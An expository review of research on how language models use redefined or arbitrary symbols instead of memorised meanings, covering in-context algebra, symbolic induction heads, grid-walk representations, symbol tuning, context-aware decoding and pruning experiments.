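
In these experiments, memorised labels eventually displaced learning from the prompt, but the opportunity to memorise had helped that learning begin. Giving a small reasoning core nothing to memorise might therefore prevent this displacement but also make the model slower to learn to use new meanings.

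### In-context algebra

Some networks can still learn when no symbol has a fixed meaning. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers on mathematical facts whose symbols changed meaning from one sequence to the next, as they do for lexinvariant models.

The facts came from groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two elements to give an element of the same set. For example, the hours 0, 1 and 2 on a three-hour clock form a group under addition, where 1 + 2 = 0. Every group has an identity element, which leaves the others unchanged, as 0 does here. Each element has an inverse that undoes it, and the rule is associative, meaning that (xy)z = x(yz). A group's order is the number of elements it has.

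Each training sequence contained 200 facts from one or more groups, with a randomly chosen letter for each element. The two short sequences below use the three-hour clock, and "dp" means d combined with p.

| | Meaning of d | Meaning of k | Meaning of p | Facts in the prompt | Answer to "dp=" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sequence | 0 | 1 | 2 | kk=p, dk=k | p |
| Second sequence | 1 | 0 | 2 | kd=d, dd=p | k |

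The network receives only the facts and the question. In the first sequence, dk=k shows that d leaves k unchanged, and only the identity can do that, so dp must be p. In the second, kd=d means that k is the identity, so dk must be d. The prompt also includes dd=p. Combining d with different elements always gives different results, so dp must be k, the only result left. The embedding of d cannot store the answer because the same question has a different answer in each sequence.

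Todd and colleagues trained their main network, which had four layers, only to predict the next token. The training groups had between 3 and 10 elements. They included addition on clocks of every size in that range, and the rotations and reflections of a triangle, a square and a pentagon.

With 200 facts in the prompt, a network could answer about 90% of questions by copying, so the researchers also tested it on questions where neither the fact nor its reversed form appeared earlier. Accuracy on these questions was low early in training, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The network was also nearly perfect on the groups of order 8 left out of its training, so it must have learned methods that apply to groups in general, as well as any details of the groups it had seen.

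The network did much worse on some structures that are not groups. On quasigroups, which need not be associative, it scored at most 50% when it could not copy, though it reached 100% with about 50 facts on questions where elimination gave a unique answer. On magmas, which need not obey any rule, it scored close to zero. The magma result is little evidence about reasoning, because a missing fact about a magma cannot be worked out from the others.

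### How the network solves the problems

Todd and colleagues identified five methods that could solve the problems and built a separate test for each. The accuracies below are for prompts with 50 facts.

| Method | Useful facts | Question | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | kc=f | kc= | f | 100% |
| Copying with the order reversed | ck=f | kc= | f | 98% |
| Recognising the identity | dk=k | dp= | p | 99% |
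| Elimination by group membership | pf=p, pp=e, pn=f, ee=n, ae=f | pe= | a | 97% |
| Associativity | gh=y, xg=f, fh=z | xy= | z | 60% |

In the elimination example, the facts show that a, e, f, n and p belong to the same group. Three of the facts combine p with something other than e, which rules out their answers (p, e and f). The fact ee=n combines something other than p with e, which rules out n and leaves only a.

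When copying was impossible, recognising the identity could solve 28.7% of the problems, averaged over prompts of different lengths. Elimination could solve another 39.1% and associativity another 16.9%, for a total of 84.7%. The network scored 87.3%, so it may have used other methods too.

That a method could produce the right answer doesn't show that the network used it. To test copying, Todd and colleagues ran the network on a prompt that contained the answer and saved the output of one attention head. They then inserted that output while the network processed a prompt where copying was impossible. The head's effect is

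P(answer with the inserted output) − P(answer without it)

One head in the last layer had an average effect of 0.91, close to the maximum of 1, while no other head exceeded 0.08. The same last-layer head had an effect of 0.48 for copying with the order reversed.

This head copies even when this gives the wrong answer. The order in which a polygon's symmetries are combined matters, since rotating a triangle and then reflecting it can give a different result from reflecting it first. When only the reversed fact was available for these symmetry groups, the head favoured the correct answer 32.5% of the time, but it favoured the letter it attended to most 97% of the time. When the researchers inserted a false version of a fact next to the true one, the head raised the probability of both answers.

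The network recognises the identity through two opposing effects. For the question "dp=", one head raises the probability of both d and p. The copying head attends to earlier facts such as dk=k and lowers the probability of d, which leaves p as the answer. Todd and colleagues produced the first effect artificially by changing the network's internal numbers in one direction, after which it answered with one of the two letters in the question 99.2% of the time, even though neither was correct. When they also inserted a false fact that made the left-hand letter look like the identity, the network chose the right-hand letter 96.1% of the time.

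Associativity was the main weakness. To find xy in the table's example, the network must recognise that y is gh, replace x(gh) with (xg)h, look up xg to get f, and then look up fh. Accuracy on such problems was about 60% with 50 facts and 40% with 200, and associativity was the last of the five to improve during training. But the result varied a good deal between training runs. In a comparison of different designs, networks that were at least 93% accurate on the general test scored between 52% and 88% on associativity.

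In the same comparison, reducing the main design from four layers to two lowered accuracy on the general test only from 99.4% to 93.5%. Large cuts in width had a bigger effect. The network still scored 96.9% with 512 numbers at each position instead of 1,024, but only 61.3% with 256 and 13.3% with 128. These results suggest that a network needs a certain capacity to work out what symbols mean, even with no facts to memorise. However, all the networks had the same limit on training, and the narrow ones might have done better with more.

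### What carries over to larger models

Next-token training gave these networks methods for handling arbitrary symbols. Large language models may use different methods, because the next word in ordinary text can be predicted in many more ways. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) compared small networks with large models more directly. They trained small networks on a kind of puzzle that Webb and other colleagues had already used to find symbolic mechanisms in large models. For example, given "mel zib zib" and then "kov dap", the network should answer "dap", because the second token repeats.

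In the small networks, as in the large models, certain heads represented the rule, such as "repeat the second token", in the same way whatever the tokens were. But the small networks applied the rule to the new pair differently. A small network can therefore be an unreliable guide to how a large one works in detail, even on almost the same puzzle.

Li and Webb also confirmed that varied data matter. They replaced the network's internal representation of one rule with that of another and counted how often the answer changed to match. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, this happened 5% of the time with two rules and 95% of the time with ten. In a separate experiment, they made every token appear in only one role during training. The networks still solved familiar puzzles almost perfectly, but swapping the representations hardly ever changed their answers, which suggests that they had memorised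 the roles. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) used sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. They likewise found that the variety of the training data determined whether transformers memorised or generalised.

Two other results from the character experiments did not carry over to Li and Webb's puzzles. Longer training made the general method fade in the character experiments, but strengthened it in puzzles with small vocabularies. A likely reason is that the puzzle tokens could fill either role, so memorising a token's role never helped, whereas a memorised character label stayed correct throughout training. Simple networks without attention also learned the puzzles' rules, although Chan and colleagues' recurrent networks had failed completely at labelling characters.

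If conclusions change this much between two artificial tasks, they may change again with ordinary language. Group problems also require no knowledge of the world, whereas a model that works out a rule about January birds and April fish needs to know what the words have in common. In-context algebra therefore cannot show how much of that knowledge a small model could do without.

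## Measurements inside trained language models

Researchers study how large language models handle new symbols by examining a model's activity, the numbers it calculates at each position and layer while it processes a prompt.

To test whether a model's activity contains information about a redefinition, a researcher might record the activity at the symbol π in many prompts, half of which redefine π, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify which prompts redefine it. If the probe also works on new prompts, the activity contains that information, though the model might not use it when it answers.

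Another method, activation patching, tests cause and effect. Todd and colleagues used it on their in-context algebra networks. A researcher might run a model on a prompt that redefines π as 462 and on another that redefines it as 815, then copy part of the activity from the second run into the first. If the model now gives the first digit as 8 instead of 4, the copied part affected the answer. This explains less if the activity came from the last layers, where it may contain little more than the finished answer, "8".

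### Three stages in an abstract rule

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to short puzzles made of random tokens. One puzzle gives the examples "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by "ks ixe", and the model has to supply the missing third item. The answer is "ks", because the third item in each example repeats the first. This rule is called ABA, and the other puzzles follow a rule called ABB, in which the third item repeats the second. With two examples, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 solved 95% of the puzzles.

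The researchers proposed that the model works in three stages, each with its own set of attention heads.

| Stage | Attention heads | What the heads do | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn tokens into variables (early layers) | Symbol abstraction heads | At the third item of each example, find the matching earlier item and record its position but not its identity | "iac" and "ptest" both become A |
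| Predict the next variable (middle layers) | Symbolic induction heads | At the end of the prompt, attend to the third item of each example and copy its variable | The next item is A |
| Turn the variable back into a token (later layers) | Retrieval heads | Find the item in the unfinished line that has this variable and copy it | A is "ks" |

To test this by patching, they needed to distinguish a copied variable from a copied token, so they inserted activity from two other kinds of prompt into the model's run on the original puzzle.

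| Prompt that supplies the activity | Its own answer | Answer to the original puzzle if the activity carries a variable | Answer if it carries a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed rule: "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest", "ixe ks" | ks | ixe | ks |
| Changed tokens: "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest", "ixe ks" | ixe | ks | ixe |

The changed-rule prompt has the same answer as the original, so copying a literal "ks" would make no difference. Copying "same as the second item" should switch the answer to "ixe". For each patch, the researchers calculated

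effect = (new − old, with the copied activity) − (new − old, without it)

where "old" and "new" are the raw scores that the model gives to "ks" and "ixe" before it converts them to probabilities.

The effects appeared where the three-stage account predicts. Activity from the changed-rule prompt had an effect at the third items in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. Activity from the changed-token prompt had an effect at the end of the prompt in later layers. For each of the three types of head, the researchers then switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effects, and the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they switched off the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to switch off nearly all of the model's heads to lower the probability as much.

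This is strong evidence, but about a very simple task. The puzzles have one-token answers and don't require the model to track a variable through a long calculation. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues report that they used 20 prompts for the patching, all of which the model had answered correctly.

The same three types of head appeared in all nine of the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models tested, the smallest with 2 billion parameters. Four sizes of GPT-2 did poorly on the puzzles and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. Yang and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may need a large enough model or enough training data. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, is not much smaller than the smallest Gemma 2, so differences in training may matter more than size here.

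The same three stages appeared in letter-string puzzles and in verbal analogies based on synonyms and antonyms. Heads with large effects in the first puzzles tended to have large effects in the letter-string puzzles too. But correlations involving the verbal analogies were low or negative, even between synonyms and antonyms. The model may therefore use a similar sequence of stages for many relations but carry them out with different heads, which is less like a single general-purpose symbol processor.

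### Whether the mechanism is symbolic

Cognitive scientists have long argued over whether a neural network needs built-in machinery for processing symbols to reason abstractly. Yang and colleagues think their results point to a resolution, in which networks need symbol processing but can develop it through training. They call the mechanism symbolic because a variable has the same representation whatever token fills it, and because the model uses the variable as a pointer to find the token.

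The first property holds only in part. The outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads mostly reflected the variable but also preserved some information about the particular tokens. But a probe trained to identify the rule with one set of tokens was over 98% accurate with completely different tokens, so part of the activity represents the rule independently of the tokens used. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the model carries out symbolic operations exactly or only approximates them. An approximation might be enough for a three-item puzzle but still cause errors in a long proof.

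Li and Webb trained small networks on similar puzzles, and the results complicate the label further. These networks had symbol abstraction heads but no pointer-like lookup afterwards. They kept the two new tokens in separate parts of the activity and rotated those parts under one rule but not the other, which put the right token where the output layer could read it. Swapping the representation of the rule switched the answer even in simple networks without attention. Such a switch shows that a network represents and uses the rule, but several quite different mechanisms can produce it.

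### Function vectors and induction heads

Across the heads of Llama 3.1 70B, Yang and colleagues found that scores for symbolic induction heads had a correlation of only 0.11 with scores for ordinary induction heads, which copy repeated sequences, but 0.86 with scores for function-vector heads, which represent the task. Symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads therefore seem to be largely the same heads, which two groups of researchers described in different terms.

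To identify function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving the capital of a country. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that Paris might follow Japan. A head got a high score if inserting its averaged output made the correct answer more probable. That output must carry some information about the task, since the shuffled examples no longer demonstrate it.

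Yin and Steinhardt compared the 2% of attention heads that scored highest as induction heads with the 2% that scored highest as function-vector heads in 12 models. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads. Researchers who switched off induction heads had therefore often weakened the function-vector mechanism as well, and could have blamed the wrong heads for the loss of accuracy. To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt kept the top heads of one type when they removed the other.

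Function-vector heads mattered more for learning from examples, most clearly in bigger models. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two types of head mattered about equally. A very small model may therefore depend more on copying, although this comparison doesn't show whether better training could change that.

Function vectors can also replace examples. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, followed the three stages in three families of models as the number of examples increased. With no examples, the models solved 1% of the problems, because nothing in the prompt specified the rule. Patching in activity from prompts with a different number of examples raised accuracy to 56%, and inserting amplified function vectors raised it to as much as 86%. With one example, patching raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. The models could often apply a rule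 that they had too little evidence to infer, so at least some of their failures came from not identifying the rule.

### Familiar words in a new arrangement

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave familiar words new relations to one another to test what happens to an old meaning when a prompt supplies a new one. Experiments with random tokens cannot test this. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", on a four-by-four grid and generated a list of words by a random walk, moving at each step to a word directly above, below, left or right. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 received only this list and had to predict the next word. A prediction was correct if the word was any neighbour of the current one on the grid.

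The researchers averaged the model's activity for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. After enough of the walk, the 16 points formed a recognisable grid. To measure this, they used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activity for word i, and the sum runs over pairs of neighbours on the grid. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar activity. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first reorganises its representations and then uses them to make predictions.

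They also tried the days of the week, which already form a circle in the model's activity, in their usual order. When the prompt arranged the days in a different circle, the usual circle still dominated, and the new one appeared only in the third and fourth directions of greatest variation. Yet with enough context, the model followed the new arrangement well. An old meaning can therefore remain prominent inside a model without controlling its answers, so finding the usual value of π in the activity would not be enough to predict anchoring.

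### A simpler explanation

Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours on the grid, so a model can predict a valid next word by copying one that followed the current word earlier, without representing the grid. Park and colleagues had considered copying, but they ruled out only a version in which a model performs perfectly once a word has appeared once or twice, and real copying may improve more gradually.

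*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) tested the idea by switching off heads in the same model. The accuracies below are the total probability the model gave to valid next words at the end of a long walk.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | About 90% |
| 32 random heads | About 85% |
| Top 4 induction heads | About 60% |
| Top 32 induction heads | About 40% |
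| Top 32 previous-token heads | About 30% |

Switching off the previous-token heads, which record each token's predecessor for the induction heads, also destroyed the grid pattern, but switching off the induction heads left it intact. Arditi therefore suggests that the grid is a by-product of the previous-token heads. In a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour, so these heads mix each word's activity with that of its neighbours. To show that this mixing could be enough to produce the grid, Arditi gave each word a list of random numbers and added the average of its neighbours' lists. Doing this once produced a clear grid.

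The explanation is incomplete. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only after many words, and Arditi acknowledges that simple mixing does not explain the delay. Without its 32 strongest induction heads, the model was still more accurate than the roughly 20% expected from spreading probability evenly over the 16 words, so it could still do part of the task. Weaker induction heads might account for this, or the model might use another method.

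*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) reports evidence for another method. The researchers mixed walks from a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words. When the two kinds of walk were equally common, Llama's activity showed both arrangements, in separate directions. The researchers argue that mere copying would have blended them. They then patched late-layer activity from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, which made grid neighbours more probable even when the two words had never been next to each other in the ring prompt.

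The patching result is weaker than it looks because the inserted activity came from a long walk on the grid, where those words had probably been next to each other. By the late layers, induction heads in that run could already have retrieved the likely next words, and the patch may just have transferred them. A second experiment partly avoids this problem. The researchers calculated a single average difference between grid and ring activity and added it to the model's activity on new ring prompts. This recovered 45% of the difference in the model's preference for grid neighbours, while random directions had almost no effect. The effect was much smaller for pairs of words that were absent from the ring prompt. The paper concludes that copying and a representation of the overall structure work together, which is plausible, but the evidence for copying is stronger.

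### Whether models can use the new arrangement

A model can predict the next word in a walk by copying, but one that had learned the grid should also be able to use it for other tasks. Lepori and colleagues tested this on three sizes of Gemma 3 and on OLMo 2, models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. They call a representation "inert" if a probe or similar measurement can find it but the model doesn't use it.

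In their first experiment, they put the walk either at the start of the model's own reply, for the model to continue, or in the user's message, with an instruction to predict the next word. The models did well in the first case and struggled in the second, although their activity reflected the grid about equally well in both. Induction heads could explain the difference in performance, because when the walk is in the user's message, the token they match at the start of the reply is a formatting marker instead of the last word of the walk.

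In the second experiment, which required more than copying, the prompt followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two rows below it, and then gave a new word. On the four-by-four grid, the open models answered correctly about 40% of the time, well above the 6% expected from choosing one of the 16 words at random, so the arrangement had some effect on their answers. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some of the models scored over 75%. These models could often work out and apply the rule, but had more trouble using a grid they had to infer from the walk. The grid was also less distinct in the models' activity when the words recurred in the examples.

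Writing out intermediate steps helped only to a point. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, leading reasoning models in 2025, did better than the open models when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash both solved essentially all the grid problems when they had the coordinates. They could also usually identify a walk as coming from a four-by-four or five-by-five grid, but this is much easier than working out where every word belongs. These scores do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

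GPT-6-astra follows the stated definitions in Redefine almost perfectly, but given the gap between inferred and stated positions, this does not show that it can reason with a meaning it has to infer from scattered uses. Failure on the grid also does not prove that models never use what they infer. Arditi cites work by Yona and colleagues in which examples in a prompt changed how a model treated a word.

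### A direction that separates reasoning from recall

A reasoning core would be easier to build if reasoning and recall were separate inside a model. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong et al., 2025) reports that a single direction in a model's activity separates prompts that call for reasoning from those that call for recall. A direction is a fixed list of weights, one for each number in the activity. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives one score for each prompt.

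Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested whether such a direction survives reinforcement learning. The study used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, with 200 mathematics problems as the reasoning prompts and 200 trivia questions as the recall prompts. The simplest way to find the direction is to subtract one average from the other:

d = average activity on reasoning prompts − average activity on recall prompts

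Scores along this direction classified 99.75% of held-out prompts correctly, the same share as a probe that could freely combine all 1,024 numbers in the activity.

Nabi then examined a version of the model that other developers had trained with reinforcement learning on school mathematics. A direction recalculated for this version separated the two groups almost as well, with 99.5% accuracy, but it differed from the original direction. The cosine between the two, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, averaged 0.45 across the layers and fell to 0.17 in the middle of the network. This matters for DiRL, a training method that calculates the direction once, before reinforcement learning, and keeps it fixed.

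A cosine of 0.45 corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees, which is a large change. But two random directions in 1,024 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the new direction was still much more similar to the old one than a random direction would be. Nabi tested each direction only on the model it came from, so we don't know how well the old direction would have worked after training. The study covers only one small model and one training run.

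The bigger difficulty is that the direction could largely represent the subject of the question. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts was 96% accurate, because mathematics problems and trivia questions have very different vocabularies. Nabi therefore describes the direction as separating two groups of tasks and does not claim to have found a mechanism for reasoning. A stricter test would keep the subject the same, for example by comparing questions about the usual value of π with questions that redefine it. It would then change the activity along the direction to see whether the model switched between the old and new values.

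A direction that passed this test would still describe the model's activity on particular prompts, not where its weights store facts. Other researchers have looked for that separation in the weights, using the curvature of the training loss to decide which parts to remove.

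## Experiments that weaken memorised knowledge in an existing model

If a model's memory of the usual value of π interferes with using a new one, weakening that memory should make the new value easier to use. Researchers have tried this by training models further, changing how they choose each token, and deleting or editing their weights. The first two approaches mostly leave stored knowledge in place and make a model rely on it less. Deleting or editing weights destroys some of that knowledge, so it comes closer to testing whether a model could work without it.

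### Training on arbitrary labels

Symbol tuning trains a model on tasks it can work out only from the examples in the prompt. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2023), Wei, Hou and colleagues took 22 sets of classification tasks, removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary ones. "Positive" and "negative" might become "foo" and "bar" in one prompt and two unrelated numbers in the next. The replacements came from a list of about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of letters, so memorising a meaning for any one of them would have helped little.

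The researchers tuned three sizes of Flan-PaLM, the post-trained version of PaLM. They then tested the models on 11 new tasks, using labels that had not appeared in the tuning. The table gives average accuracy before and after symbol tuning, where guessing would score 42.4%.

| Parameters | Usual labels, with instructions | Meaningless labels, with instructions | Meaningless labels, no instructions |
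|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9% → 57.6% | 42.4% → 58.2% | 44.2% → 52.8% |
| 62 billion | 74.3% → 75.5% | 57.0% → 71.4% | 50.5% → 60.3% |
| 540 billion | 82.2% → 84.4% | 70.7% → 80.0% | 58.1% → 63.6% |

With meaningless labels, each of the two smaller models scored higher after tuning than the untuned model of the next size up. Wei and colleagues describe this as a roughly tenfold saving in computation. The leads were only 0.7 to 2.3 points on at most 1,100 questions, so it is safer to treat the results as ties.

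These comparisons are also between a tuned small model and an untuned large one. When both were tuned, the 62-billion-parameter model led the 8-billion one by 13.2 points with instructions and 7.5 without, close to its leads before tuning (14.6 and 6.3). The largest model's lead over the 62-billion one shrank from 13.7 to 8.6 points with instructions and from 7.6 to 3.3 without, but the largest model had only a quarter as many tuning steps.

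With the usual labels, the smallest model's accuracy fell by 6 to 7 points, perhaps because it had overfitted to the tuning data and lost some of its earlier knowledge. The larger models improved slightly on the same prompts.

Flipped labels test more directly whether tuning weakened the old meanings. Wei and colleagues scored answers by the flipped labels, so a model that followed the usual meanings would score well below 50%. Tuning raised the three models' scores by 26.5, 33.7 and 34.0 points, but on average they still did not significantly beat guessing. They had largely stopped following the usual meanings but, except on a few tasks, had not reliably learned the reversed ones. The tuned models did about as well as the base PaLM models or better, so symbol tuning mostly restored an ability that instruction training had removed.

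Tuning also helped with puzzles that need very little knowledge of the world. The model had to find a rule, such as "remove the last number from the list" in one set of puzzles or "swap the zeros and ones in the string" in another.

| Parameters | Gain on list puzzles | Gain on string puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 18.2 points | 15.3 points |
| 62 billion | 11.1 points | 15.3 points |
| 540 billion | 3.6 points | 4.7 points |

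On the list puzzles, a version of the 62-billion-parameter model that had trained on more text outperformed the untuned 540-billion-parameter model after tuning. The tuning tasks all involved classifying language, so the models seem to have learned something fairly general about working from examples. Some of this gain may also have come from undoing the effects of instruction training.

### Resetting embeddings

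An invented word like "Gigamuru" usually reaches a model as several familiar pieces, each with a trained embedding. A token with a random embedding is harder to handle because the model has stored nothing about it. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, studied how the ability to handle such tokens changes during training. They used versions of BERT, a model that fills gaps in a sentence using the words on both sides. They gave it sentences like "The gluck is wug", with random embeddings for the noun and the adjective, so the model could tell which was which only from their positions.

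Early in training, a probe could distinguish the two using the model's activity, but by the end it did no better than chance. The models' use of context for tokens they had trained on faded much more slowly. A next-token model with 1.4 billion parameters also lost the ability to handle random tokens. Singh and colleagues had stopped in-context learning from fading by penalising large weights, but in small networks this penalty did not preserve in-context learning for random tokens.

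Anand and colleagues then trained small networks on an artificial grammar and replaced all the embeddings with new random ones every 1,000 steps. Because a memorised embedding soon became useless, the networks had to keep working out each token's role from its context. They became nearly perfect on tokens they had never seen, but could no longer store anything lasting in their embeddings. When the researchers stopped the resets partway through training, the networks memorised common tokens and still used context for rare and new ones. The researchers could adjust the balance between memorisation and context by choosing when to stop.

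Anand and colleagues tried a gentler version on an existing model. They trained GPT-2 Large on ordinary text for 2,000 steps, giving about 10% of the tokens random embeddings at each step and restoring the original embeddings afterwards. The model became much better at simple syllogisms (all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C) in which A was an unseen token. Ordinary training on the same text did not help. They present this as a proof of concept, and it covers one simple kind of argument. GPT-2 kept all its original embeddings, so it learned to handle unseen tokens without having to give up what it had stored about familiar ones.

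### Adjusting the choice of each token

Context-aware decoding leaves the weights alone. At each step, it runs the model once with the new information and once without it, then favours the tokens that the information made more likely. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, give each possible token y the score

p(y | context, question)^(1+α) ÷ p(y | question)^α

and rescale the scores so that they add up to 1. The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

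Suppose a prompt redefines π as 462, and the model then gives "4" a 40% probability of being the first digit and "3" a 60% probability. Without the redefinition, it gives "4" only 1%. With α = 0.5, the calculation is as follows.

| First digit | With the redefinition | Without it | Score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.40^1.5 ÷ 0.01^0.5 = 2.53 | 84% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.60^1.5 ÷ 0.99^0.5 = 0.47 | 16% |

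The model would have anchored on 3, and now it answers 4. With α = 1 the probability of 4 rises to 98%.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of conflict, with α = 1. In NQ-Swap, a document contains a random name in place of the true answer to a question, and the model should answer with that name. In MemoTrap, the model must end a well-known saying with a different word. The table also includes results on the original documents, which have no deliberate conflict. Each cell gives accuracy with ordinary decoding, then with context-aware decoding.

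| Model | Altered documents | Altered sayings | Original documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 19.1% → 41.2% | 22.5% → 47.3% | 31.9% → 39.9% |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 16.1% → 36.8% | 37.1% → 57.3% | 22.8% → 32.1% |
| LLaMA 13B | 11.7% → 36.7% | 23.8% → 57.1% | 22.3% → 33.6% |
| LLaMA 30B | 9.6% → 37.7% | 25.8% → 50.6% | 23.8% → 34.0% |
| Flan-T5 3B, post-trained | 71.4% → 73.3% | 69.2% → 72.2% | 81.8% → 80.3% |
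| Flan-T5 11B, post-trained | 73.0% → 77.1% | 82.0% → 88.7% | 85.5% → 82.5% |

The large gains for base models show that the altered answer was often available to the model even when it answered from memory. But these models also gained 8 to 11 points on the original documents, so some of the improvement probably came from relying more on the document in general. Post-training made a much bigger difference than the adjustment did, though Flan-T5 had an advantage because its training included the original questions.

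Shi and colleagues report that the benefit grew with size across seven models in Meta's OPT series, and take this as a sign that larger models rely more on memory. The detailed results are less consistent. In three pairs of base models, the larger model gained less on altered documents in the GPT-Neo pair and in the pair of the two biggest OPT models, and gained more only in the LLaMA pair. With ordinary decoding, though, the larger model in each pair gave the altered answer less often, which does suggest that it relied more on memory.

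The method requires someone to specify which part of the prompt to leave out of the second run. Running the model twice also takes about twice the computation, as *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts* (2024) points out. The method may also help less when a model writes out its reasoning, because both runs include the text the model has written so far. Once the model has written "π is now 462", the run without the redefinition also contains the new value.

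### When the context is wrong

A redefinition in a prompt is correct by definition, but a document from the web may be wrong. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how models respond to wrong documents. They first asked each model three versions of every question without a document to find out which facts it knew, and then supplied a right or wrong document. When the model's memory was right and the document was wrong, four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters gave the true answer only 1% to 5% of the time with ordinary decoding. For example, all four answered Lyon when given a document that named it as the capital of France. With context-aware decoding at α = 1, the rate of true answers fell below 1%.

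These models therefore followed documents readily and needed little further intervention to do so. The intervention also lowered scores when the document was correct. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 60% to 22% on facts it had not known, and from 65% to 21% on facts it had known.

One reason is that the adjustment applies to every token, including the one that ends an answer. When asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama 3 answered "Sudan" before the adjustment but copied out a whole sentence about Sudan's pyramids after it. Qwen2.5 shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". Jiang and colleagues counted only exact matches as correct, so the scores exaggerate how often the models got the facts wrong.

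However, some of the errors were real. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) describe a model that, under ordinary decoding, correctly named Michael Gambon as the second actor to play Dumbledore, both with and without a passage that named him. Context-aware decoding with the passage changed the answer to Richard Harris, the first actor. The method favours tokens whose probability rises by the largest proportion when the passage is added. A name that the model already expected cannot gain much, whereas an unlikely name can become many times more probable and still be unlikely.

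Both teams propose deciding at each token whether to rely on memorised knowledge or the context. Jiang and colleagues' version raised accuracy to between 16% and 33% when the model was given wrong documents. Tao and Agrawal found that their system needed a contrastive adjustment of this kind for only 1% to 2% of tokens. In a small test, removing the adjustment changed the scores by at most one point, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right source.

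### Removing weights

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023), Jin, Clement and colleagues compared how pruning affects a model's recall of facts and its use of information in the prompt. They pruned models with up to 33 billion parameters, without retraining them, and recorded how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

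| Task | Source of the answer | Share of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Memory | 30% |
| Questions about entries in a database of facts | Memory | 40% |
| Trivia questions with a supporting text | Memory or prompt | 50% |
| Search-engine questions with a supporting text | Memory or prompt | 60% |
| Questions with a text that gives a made-up answer | Prompt, against memory | 70% |
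| Classifying inputs by a rule shown in examples | Prompt | 60% |

Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared separately trained models of different sizes, so it is not specific to pruning. Of these tests, the one with made-up answers is the most like redefining a symbol, and performance on it held up under the most pruning. Pruning may have helped by weakening the memorised answer that competes with the made-up one, although made-up answers may also just be easy to copy from the prompt.

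All these tasks have short answers. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025) tested longer reasoning in DeepSeek's R1 and smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1's written solutions. The tests covered competition mathematics (AIME), logical inference (FOLIO), the timing of events, and questions that require combining several facts (MuSiQue). The models had to answer the MuSiQue questions from memory.

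| Model | AIME | FOLIO | Timing of events | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 671 billion parameters | 73.3% | 76.4% | 99.6% | 17.0% |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 65.6% | 79.8% | 99.9% | 13.3% |
| The same, with half its weights removed | 23.3% | 71.6% | 97.6% | 6.7% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 64.4% | 82.3% | 99.9% | 2.7% |
| The same, with half its weights removed | 25.6% | 75.1% | 97.9% | 2.3% |
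| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 42.2% | 71.9% | 81.5% | 0.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of weights affects knowledge more than reasoning. The distilled Qwen model is good evidence for this. It averaged 82.2% on the three reasoning tests, close to R1's 83.1%, but answered far fewer of the MuSiQue questions.

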